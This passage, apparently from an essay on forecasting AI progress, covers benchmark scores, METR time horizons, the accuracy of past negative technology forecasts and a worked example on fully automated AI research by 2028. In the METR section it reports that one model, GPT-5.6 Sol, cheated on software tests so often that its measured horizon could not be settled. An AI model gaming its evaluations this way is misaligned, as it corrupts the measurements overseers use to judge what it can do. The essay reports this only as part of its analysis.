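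Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games with no instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. The foundation's September report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives Astra's score as 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the model each game and passes on its moves. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. Only the 62.7% is comparable with the earlier scores, but the difference between Astra's two scores shows that a low score can be due to the harness as well as the model.

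FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. Fourteen months later Astra scored 97.6%, the Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Astra took a different version of the test, because Epoch AI, which runs it, had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Wrong answer keys could have lowered the early models' scores, but not by much. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% would still have solved only about 9% of the rest.

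Scores near zero are a poor guide to later scores because steady progress on a test usually looks like no progress for a long time and then like a sudden leap. The steady progress is easier to see in odds than in percentages. Between March and September, the odds of success on ARC-AGI-3 rose more than 300-fold, from about 1 to 199 to about 1.7 to 1. If the odds had grown by the same factor each month, the score would have been only about 8% halfway through and around 30% by late July, very close to what Claude Opus 5 scored. Three scores from two companies can't establish a law, but they illustrate the pattern.

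A forecaster who sees a score of 0.5% on a test can't tell whether models will pass it in six months or five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* adds that a test hard enough to challenge future models usually doesn't exist yet, and that models master most tests soon after their release, so no single test provides a long trend to extend.

High scores are also weak evidence that AGI is near. Models have mastered many tests that people once expected to require something like general intelligence, but they still can't do most jobs. If models would probably pass a test even if AGI weren't near, passing it can't raise the probability that AGI is near by much.

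### Measures that have moved less

Most tests use tasks that a computer can mark. When METR added tasks that call for judgement, models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. These skills are better candidates for a missing precursor than performance on a mathematics exam, because research involves choosing what to test and judging arguments. But the measures are new, and a single low score can't show whether scores are stuck or have only recently begun to rise.

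In July 2026 METR also tried to put a price on AI research. It used a public contest where volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that each 1% cut in training time takes about $2,500 of human labour. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record that was already very fast. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when checked, while GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. METR calls the largest budget at which AI is better value than human labour the expenditure horizon, and it ranged from $0 to $3,300. These figures are low, but only the newer models scored above zero.

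The writer Ramez Naam makes the strongest case that AI does worse on real work than its test scores suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses Google's and OpenAI's own data to estimate the length of research task that AI completes 80% of the time. He gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on test scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those estimates implied.

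Naam's 16 minutes and OpenAI's jump from 23% to 46% describe the same company's work in overlapping periods. Both can be right because reliability on short tasks and occasional success on long ones don't have to improve together. Naam's measure is better for a planner who wants AI to work unsupervised, because an agent that fails half the time needs somebody to check everything it does.

### How far to trust a trend line

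Extending a trend lets a forecaster use progress that hasn't yet produced anything impressive. It can also make a forecast look more precise than it is, because a single line shows no margin of error. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2016) measured how large that margin should be, using cost records for 53 technologies. For each past year, they forecast later costs using only the data available by then and compared the forecasts with what happened.

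In their simplest model, the logarithm of the cost falls by the same average amount each year, plus or minus a random shock. If the shocks have a standard deviation of *σ* and the forecaster has *m* years of data, the typical error *τ* years ahead is

*σ × √(τ + τ²/m)*

The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from errors in measuring the past trend, and it grows faster because a small error in the slope puts the forecast further off each year.

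Suppose the cost of a battery has fallen about 10% a year for ten years, with shocks of about 15%. If the trend continues, the cost will be 37% of today's in ten years and will take 23 years to reach 10%. The typical error at ten years is 0.15 × √20, or 0.67, which means a factor of about two in either direction. A 90% fall within ten years therefore has about a 4% chance, allowing for the forecaster's need to estimate the size of the shocks from only ten years of data. A forecaster who relied on the trend line alone would wrongly rule it out. Farmer and Lafond found that real errors were larger than this simple model implies, because one year's shock partly carries over into the next.

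Progress also sometimes jumps far ahead of its trend. AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends for *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) and found ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at the old rate in one step. The first transatlantic telegraph did this for the speed of sending a message across the ocean, and nuclear weapons did it for the energy in a given weight of explosive. The researchers looked for trends likely to contain such jumps, and the records cover long periods, so the chance of a jump in a typical technology in any particular decade is much lower than ten in 37. It could still be above 1%, which is too high for a trend line alone to rule out a technology's arrival.

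### METR's time horizon

People most often extend the trend in METR's *time horizon* to AGI. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure to put easy and hard tasks on one scale. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has an AI model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though the model usually finishes them much sooner.

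The paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), METR calculated at the time that models would reach month-long tasks (167 working hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Growth then sped up, and *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* puts the doubling time since 2024 at four months. At that rate, it projects month-long tasks by the end of 2027.

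In May 2026 METR published an estimate that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Many people would take a system that could do a year's work, about 2,000 hours, as a sign that AI can do research by itself. Getting from 16 hours to 2,000 takes a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours after 28 months, in September 2028. If each takes seven months, it would get there after 49 months, in June 2030.

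The calculation depends on three numbers, and none of them is secure.

A trend-line forecast depends on its starting point, which can be hard to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR then had. Only five of its 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR (2026) acknowledged that it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are almost four doublings apart, which moves the forecast date by 15 months at the faster rate and more than two years at the slower one. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes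 METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its horizon was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating, and METR endorsed neither figure.

METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

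The doubling time is also uncertain. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing they used for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and that share can't rise indefinitely. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that this increase had produced a one-time gain, equal to less than a year of the older trend. If the horizon doubled every four months for one more year and every seven months after that, the seven doublings would take 40 months. But AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the doubling time further.

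METR fits a steady exponential because that matches the data better than the alternatives it tried, and it has seen no slowdown. It also notes that the early part of a curve that later levels off looks just like an exponential. The data therefore can't establish whether or where growth will stop.

A trend can still rule things out over very short periods. In August 2025, when GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) couldn't see how any model would reach eight times that by the end of the year. By Naam's account, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours, nearly ten times as much, in early 2026, so the same claim about the end of 2026 would have been wrong.

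The 2,000 hours is the least secure number, because nobody has measured how long a task AI must complete before it can do research alone. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, doubts that year-long tasks are a separate kind of task. A year-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter jobs, unlike fixing one bug, which ten people can't usefully split between them. If AI "managers" could divide up projects well enough, models that reliably did 80-hour tasks might carry out projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on long projects benefit from understanding the whole. In March she already thought her January forecast of a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026 was much too low.

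The required length could also be far more than 2,000 hours. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite right answer, and METR measures their length by timing people who are new to the project. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks rarely involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes that are hard to undo, and concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That conclusion is too strong, since a model that couldn't do tidy two-hour tasks would be unlikely to manage untidy ones. But if real research is much harder than tidy tasks of the same length, a model might need a horizon of 20,000 hours on METR's tasks to do a year of research.

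| Horizon needed | Doublings from 16 hours | Months at 4 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 2.3 | 9 | 16 |
| 167 hours | 3.4 | 14 | 24 |
| 2,000 hours | 7.0 | 28 | 49 |
| 20,000 hours | 10.3 | 41 | 72 |

If the starting point is Naam's 16 minutes of real work at 80% success, instead of 16 hours of test tasks at 50%, reaching 2,000 hours requires about 13 doublings. That would take 52 months at the faster rate and 90 at the slower one, or longer if performance on real work improves as slowly as Naam believes. Someone could use the 90 months to rule out AI that does a year's research by 2030, or the nine months to predict it for early 2027. Either way, they would first have to show why the required length, starting point and growth rate behind their figure are right.

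## How confident negative forecasts have fared

A planner who can't check the argument that a technology won't arrive by a given date might look instead at how similar forecasts have turned out. Collections of famous mistakes suggest that experts who say "no" are often wrong within a few years, but on most lists of dated predictions, "no" is nearly always right.

### Three famous mistakes

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from splitting atoms was "talking moonshine". We can be fairly sure he said this because *The Times* reported it the next day, according to Today in Science History. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read the report and looked for a way Rutherford could be wrong. He realized that if a nucleus absorbed one neutron and released two,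 those two could split more nuclei and keep the reaction going. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first chain reaction of this kind.

In early 1939, soon after the discovery that uranium nuclei can split, Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". The physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. The story comes from Leo Szilard, who told it many years later.

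Wilbur Wright's 1901 remark that people would not fly for fifty years has the weakest source. He made it to his brother after a disappointing season of gliding, and it became public through a speech he gave in 1908, when he was already famous for flying. He may have meant it as a forecast, or he may have been tired and fed up.

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke based a law on cases like these: when a distinguished but elderly scientist says that something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he says it is impossible, he is very probably wrong. Clarke distinguished people like Newcomb, who had the relevant facts but failed to follow them through, from people like Rutherford, who spoke before anyone had discovered a vital fact. A careful reader could have caught Newcomb's mistake, but nobody in 1933 could have known that uranium nuclei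 split and release spare neutrons, which physicists discovered in 1938 and 1939.

Clarke's law is false if taken literally, because elderly scientists have correctly called perpetual motion impossible for well over a century. Isaac Asimov, another science-fiction writer, proposed an exception for ideas with fervent public support, which he thought the scientists were probably right to reject, but neither he nor Clarke counted any cases.

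### How much the stories prove

Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky have used these three stories to argue that a leading scientist's confident dismissal deserves only limited trust. The stories support this conclusion, but less strongly than they seem to.

Rutherford was talking about one method, which used a machine his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had built to fire protons at atoms. Hardly any of the protons hit a nucleus, and nobody has ever got useful power that way. Backreaction's *Advent calendar 23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, calls his remark perfectly reasonable in that context and compares the method to fuelling an engine with antimatter made at CERN. He was wrong only if he meant that no other method would work, because he had no evidence for that. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory the year before, and a neutron gets into a nucleus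 easily because it has no charge.

Rutherford may not have believed the broader claim. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he understood better than anyone how much energy the nucleus held, and feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace. That fear would have given him a reason to play the possibility down. If he did, the story shows that experts' public statements can differ from their beliefs, and is weaker evidence about how well they forecast.

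Rutherford also gave no date. He was wrong by about nine months if he meant that nobody would start a chain reaction within ten years, but right if he meant that nobody would generate electricity from nuclear energy within fifteen years, because an American reactor first did that in December 1951.

Fermi's 10% may not have been a mistake, because some events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 10% do happen. But someone who heard only the words "remote possibility" would probably have taken them to mean far less than 10% and stopped thinking about it. The wording could therefore mislead a listener as much as a mistake about the physics would. Asking for a number, as Rabi did, clarifies the wording but doesn't correct a mistake about the physics. The number also went out of date quickly, because by March 1939 experiments in New York and Paris had shown that splitting uranium releases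 spare neutrons.

The most serious weakness is that people chose these stories because the forecasts failed. Suppose scientists have made 10,000 confident negative forecasts about technology. If 1% were wrong, there are 100 mistakes to choose from, and if 50% were wrong, there are 5,000. A writer will find three good stories in either case, so the stories hardly help to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 50%.

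One reply is that even hand-picked examples are evidence if they come from a small enough set. If history contains only about 100 technologies as important as flight and nuclear energy, and those two surprised leading experts, then at least 2% of such technologies did, which is above a 1% threshold.

The failure rate depends on whether we count technologies or forecasts. Suppose experts considered each of the 100 technologies once a decade for ten decades, and each one arrived in the tenth. For 98 of them, the experts said "not this decade" nine times and then correctly forecast its arrival. For the other two, they said "not this decade" all ten times and were wrong the last time. Two of their 902 negative forecasts were therefore wrong, which is a failure rate of 2% by technology but 0.2% by forecast.

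A better defense of the stories is that anyone who wants to disqualify a failed forecast can find a reason: it was private, it had no date, or a newspaper shortened it. Most experts today speak just as loosely, so a planner who dismisses the moonshine story because Rutherford gave no date should give equally little weight to a professor who says that AGI is "nowhere near".

Rutherford's remark also helped bring about what he was dismissing, because it set Szilard thinking. That makes the timing less of a coincidence. It also makes such remarks less reliable as forecasts, because a public "no" can provoke a talented person into proving it wrong. Yudkowsky noticed this at the conference where he asked a panel what AI couldn't do within two years. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company DeepMind, was in the room, and the speakers knew he might have his researchers do whatever they named.

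### Forecasts that somebody scored

A list written in advance is a fairer test, provided somebody scores every item on it. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright later had eight people with scientific and industrial experience rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from a truly remarkable prediction down to "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the forecasts received an average rating of at least "a good prediction", which Albright counted as accurate. The panel gave its best marks to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers in business, and its worst to forecasts of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for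 mining.

Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates that these innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser considered whether they could have meant something weaker by looking at their second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities. They described those as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities between 17% and 83%. This implies that they gave each of the 100 innovations on the main list a probability above 83%, so they expected at least 83 to arrive, and about 45 did. Muehlhauser concluded that they were hugely overconfident, but noted that many of the forecasts were vague and that nobody had polled other experts at the time for comparison.

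Kahn and Wiener's mistakes were therefore mostly predictions of too much, too soon. Their book also contains exclusion claims, in a list of ten radical possibilities that they did not believe would happen by 2000. The list included antigravity and interstellar travel, which were easy to get right. Even if all ten claims were correct, the exact form of the rule of three would still allow a failure rate as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

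In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran a more careful exercise at RAND, using a method called Delphi. They sent about 80 experts several rounds of questionnaires and showed them between rounds how widely the answers varied, so they could reconsider without arguing face to face. The panel expected a crewed landing on the Moon around 1970, and it happened in 1969. The panel also expected controlled fusion power and a crewed landing on Mars in the 1980s, but neither has happened yet.

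Other scored forecasts have done better. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) assessed predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and found them quite accurate overall. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, used scores for the non-fiction predictions of Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the three best-known science-fiction writers of their time.

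Readers of Karnofsky's post soon found that the scores depended on how the scorers interpreted old predictions. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, and the scorers marked this wrong because they took him to mean travel for ordinary people. One reader objected that the first satellite went up eight years later, but then found the original passage, which discusses hospitals for old people on the Moon, and admitted that it supported the scorers. After the same reader complained, the scorers also withdrew the credit they had given Heinlein for predicting that one electronic brain would control all aircraft.

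Scoring Heinlein's predictions doesn't show what sceptics of the time said, or whether they were right for the reasons they gave. If he expected a technology by 1980 and it arrived in 2010, a sceptic who said "not by 1980" was right, but one who said "never" was wrong.

Kahn and Wiener's list is also weak evidence for ruling technologies out. About half of the innovations they called very likely arrived within 33 years. That is a good reason to doubt a 90% forecast, but a planner who ruled out everything on the list would have been wrong 45 times.

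### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks is one of the few people who have published a long list of forecasts that technologies would not arrive by given dates and then reviewed it every year. On 1 January 2018, in *My Dated Predictions*, he made forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight (Brooks, 2018). He had noticed that people tend to underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first successful demonstration. His "no earlier than" forecasts fail if the event happens before 1 January of the stated year. Each year he has scored the forecasts whose dates have arrived, using green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic (Brooks, 2020, *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*).

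*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) reprints the full list, which contains 17 "no earlier than" dates that had passed by the start of 2026. An eighteenth entry, on when companies would deploy conversational agents, gives only the date "2025". None of the 17 is a clear miss. No public freeway has a lane for driverless cars only, no company has landed supplies on Mars, and even in 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo served five major American cities rather than ten.

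Three of the 17 could count as misses on a strict reading, and so could one whose date is still six years off.

| Event | Brooks's earliest date | What happened first | What a judge would have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points | 2021 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 | Whether the suburbs count as a major city |
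| Driverless package delivery in part of a major US city | 2023 | The company Nuro began delivering pizzas by driverless vehicle in part of Houston in 2021 | Whether a small pizza service counts |
| Laboratory demonstration of a conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids obvious repetition | 2023 | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 | Whether ChatGPT's memory was long enough and its style varied enough |
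| Driverless taxis in a major US city that pick up and drop off anywhere in their area | 2032 | Waymo already sells rides of roughly this kind in several cities | Whether a car with remote human helpers is driverless |

The last row matters most, because if it is a miss, Brooks was wrong by about eight years. He has a category, "hemming and hawing", for cases where a company seems to have achieved something he said would take much longer but has not delivered what people were promised. In his view, people were promised cars that drive themselves, and Waymo's cars rely on human help.

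*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes how many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked junctions when the power failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Waymo also pays casual workers around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

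There is also a case for calling Waymo driverless, since nobody sits at the wheel or steers remotely for most of the ride, and human taxi drivers also call their office for help. Which view to take depends on the purpose. A taxi drivers' union should count Waymo as driverless, because its members are losing fares to it. An engineer who wants to know whether software can handle any street by itself has reason to agree with Brooks.

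But he should apply the same rule to all his forecasts. He also predicted that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and in mid-2026 he announced that for this forecast he would count services like Waymo's, which use remote helpers, as driverless. Under that rule, the 50-city forecast still looks safe, but the 2032 forecast, which he lists as open, has probably already failed.

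Brooks has declared six "no earlier than" forecasts correct ahead of time, with dates in 2027 and 2028, mostly because too little time remains for the changes to happen. Waymo planned to reach ten cities in 2026, and he couldn't see it growing fivefold in 2027. Electric cars made up less than 8.5% of American car sales in 2025, so they won't make up 30% in 2026. Nobody has reliably demonstrated a robot that can help an old person out of bed, let alone one that can also help with washing and using the toilet, so nobody will deploy one before 2028. He is probably right about all six. But counting likely successes early while leaving a likely failure open until 2032 makes his record look better in the meantime than it should.

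If we count all 17 forecasts as correct, the exact form of the rule of three allows a failure rate of up to 16%. Adding the six early calls lowers that limit to 12%. It would take 30 correct forecasts with no misses to bring it just under 10%, and about 300 to bring it to 1%. Brooks's forecasts have come due at a rate of about two a year, so reaching 300 would take about 140 more years. If a strict judge counted the three disputed forecasts among the 17 as misses, the limit would rise to about 40%.

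Even these limits are too generous, since they assume that the forecasts succeed or fail independently. Several are about driverless taxis, and one breakthrough in driving software could have made them all wrong. Brooks also didn't state probabilities, so "no earlier than 2028" could mean that he gave an earlier arrival a 20% chance or a 0.1% chance. His record supports the view that he is a good judge of how slowly machines reach the market, but it isn't enough to show that something he rules out has less than a 1% chance of happening.

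His clear mistakes were all on the optimistic side. He thought two companies would have launched people into orbit on American rockets by 2022, but the second company, Boeing, didn't do so until 2024. He expected weekly suborbital tourist flights by 2026, but in January of that year Blue Origin, one of the two companies in the business, suspended its flights for two years. He says he was "a little too optimistic" overall, although he thinks many readers in 2018 found him very pessimistic.

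Brooks's list also leaves out surprises about which he made no forecast. When he wrote it, SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times, and by the start of 2026 the total was 582. The total grew by about 38% a year for eight years, a rate that Brooks calls very high for any complex technology and says he did not foresee. He had made no forecast about Falcon 9, so this doesn't count as a miss. He did predict that something new would become the "next big thing" in AI no earlier than 2023, but he says he was lucky with the date and had no idea that it would be language models.

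He nearly included a forecast of when the price of Bitcoin, then around $13,000, would fall to $200. He dropped it because he had no expertise in the market and it made no sense to him. Bitcoin has not come anywhere near $200 since. Leaving out subjects he didn't understand was good practice, and it is one reason his record has so few errors. We shouldn't expect the same success from someone who makes negative forecasts about everything.

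### A tournament with 169 forecasters

Brooks is one person, and he chose his own questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked many people the same set of questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Institute, 169 people took part between June and October, some superforecasters and the others experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. The Institute paid them for persuading each other as well as for accuracy. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that they worked through four stages of discussion and that their forecasts were final on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

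By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Three other questions were about scores on AI tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

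| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The superforecasters gave the Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance less than three years before it happened. A planner who trusted that forecast would have ruled out the gold with a threshold of 5%, but not with a threshold of 1%. One event is not enough to show that a 2.3% forecast was wrong, but the other three outcomes were also well above what the superforecasters expected.

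Each of the four results in the table is two to four times as probable on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. The results aren't independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and that pushed up all four. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. The correct combined ratio is somewhere between the ratio for a single result and 65.

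In the same tournament, both groups expected far too much of climate technology, so the AI results don't show that people generally underestimate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 32 times as much, and the median expert 60 times. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were closer on AI and further off on climate. Moving every forecast date earlier, or every date later, would reduce the error in one field and increase it in the other.

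Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median forecast of the whole group was much better than the typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

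The Institute's partial explanation is that many of the questions were about unlikely events that then didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. A rule that never predicts anything new is very hard to beat on questions like those, but it would have been completely wrong on the Olympiad question.

Forecasters have kept underestimating AI since then. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Institute concluded in its report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

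A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so each is worth nearly 7 percentage points. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, including only two that no model had solved before. The experts' forecast for 2030 was still too low, because the question asked for the best score, which is already 33%. But the jump from one problem to five probably overstates the underlying progress.

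In July 2026 the Institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its ongoing test of forecasting skill. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price before answering. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked how many of the 527 people and systems on the site had done better than someone who simply copied that price. About 26 would appear to succeed by luck alone at the usual 5% level. After allowing for this, none had. The median superforecaster and one AI system came closest. Copying the price is as mechanical as assuming no change, and it was just as hard to beat. The price could still have been wrong on the rare questions where something surprising happened, since there are too few of those to affect the average much.

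### Why "no" usually wins

Suppose a technology will arrive 48 years from now, and every five years, starting today, a sceptic says it won't arrive in the next five. The sceptic gets nine of ten forecasts right, a 90% success rate, without learning anything about the technology. With one-year windows, the rate would be 98%. Short windows make "no" a safe answer for almost any technology, so a long list of correct negative forecasts can come from understanding or from habit.

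The usual way of scoring forecasts, which is to add up the squared errors, barely separates an overconfident forecaster from an accurate one. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 events a 0.1% chance, another gives each a 1% chance, and one of the events happens. The first forecaster scores 0.998 and the second 0.990, where lower is better. The scores differ by less than 1%, even though the second forecaster was right about how often such events happen and the first was ten times too low. A logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes giving a tiny chance to something that happens, separates them better, at 7.0 against 5.6. But the overconfident forecaster is ahead on either score until one of the events happens.

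A planner can lose a lot of money by relying on forecasts that are almost always right. Suppose a ministry faces 100 decisions about whether to spend $1 million on storage for a vaccine that may not arrive, and would lose $200 million if a vaccine arrived and it had no storage. If it says "no" every time and one of the 100 vaccines arrives, it will have been right 99% of the time and lost $200 million. Buying the storage every time would have cost $100 million.

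Transformative technologies are an extreme case of this, because very few have ever arrived. A record of forecasts about electric-car sales, rocket launches and hydrogen prices contains no events of that kind, and someone can be excellent at forecasting ordinary events without special insight into the exceptional ones. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought the rest of the century would be. One question still open is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The two groups were equally accurate on the resolved questions, so their records don't help in choosing between these forecasts.

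A planner needs to know how often experts are right when they say "no", and also how often they say "no" shortly before a technology arrives. Suppose experts consider 1,000 cases in which a technology might arrive within ten years, and it does in 100 of them. They say "no" in 855 of the 900 cases where nothing arrives and in 40 of the 100 where something does. Their "no" is then right in 855 of 895 cases, or 95.5%, so a technology they dismiss has a 4.5% chance of arriving. But they have also missed 40% of the technologies that arrived.

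For the experts' "no" to bring the chance below 1%, they could miss at most eight of the 100 technologies that arrived. Stories like Rutherford's show that experts miss some, but not whether they miss eight or 40. To find out, someone would have to list technologies that arrived, chosen without regard to whether they surprised anyone, and look up what experts were saying about them ten years earlier.

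## Worked example: fully automated AI research by the end of 2028

In December 2026 a government might be deciding whether to prepare for AI companies that no longer need researchers. An adviser might tell it not to, because "no AI system will carry out AI research and development without human researchers by 31 December 2028." Nobody's forecasting record is long enough to show whether the adviser is right, so the government has to examine the claim itself.

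Fully automated AI research matters because an AI system that builds a better one could hand the work over to its successor, which might then do it faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines *recursive self-improvement* as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human help. Anthropic wrote that "we are not there yet" and that recursive self-improvement isn't inevitable.

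### Fixing the event

The adviser hasn't specified what counts as research, how much people may help or who decides. To classify its own research, OpenAI uses a scheme from Epoch AI with six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and data sets, running the training, analysing the results and communicating them. The government can use the first five to write a claim that somebody can score:

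*The probability that, between 1 December 2026 and 31 December 2028, an AI system produces a new model better than any its company had before, with no person doing any of the deciding, designing, building, running or analysing, is below 1%. Three outside experts with access to the company's records will judge this by 30 June 2029.*

People may still ask for a better model, pay for the computers and switch them off. The new model has to be the company's best because a small demonstration would be much easier. In *Import AI 455*, the newsletter issue with his 60% forecast, Clark (2026) expects a demonstration with a less advanced model within a year or two. The judges need access to company records because companies often don't release their best models.

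The claim is about whether a company actually replaces its researchers with AI. If a company had a system able to replace them but kept them on, out of caution or because the law required it, the adviser would be right. A government that worries about the ability itself needs a second claim, about whether such a system will exist, and should give that a higher probability.

A 1% threshold would suit a government that could avert a $2 billion loss by spending $20 million on inspectors now.

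The best-known forecasts are about events other than fully automated AI research. OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an automated researcher that works "under human supervision". Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions, but OpenAI could reach the goal with people checking the work, in which case the adviser would still be right. The goal is also a target, so it doesn't show how likely OpenAI is to succeed.

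Clark's 60% is about what AI will be able to do. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by the end of 2028 someone will more likely than not be able to ask an AI system to make a better version of itself and have it do so "completely autonomously". The adviser would be wrong only if a company also allowed an AI system to do this.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. But a company with that preference might still get better results from using both.

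### How much of the research AI does now

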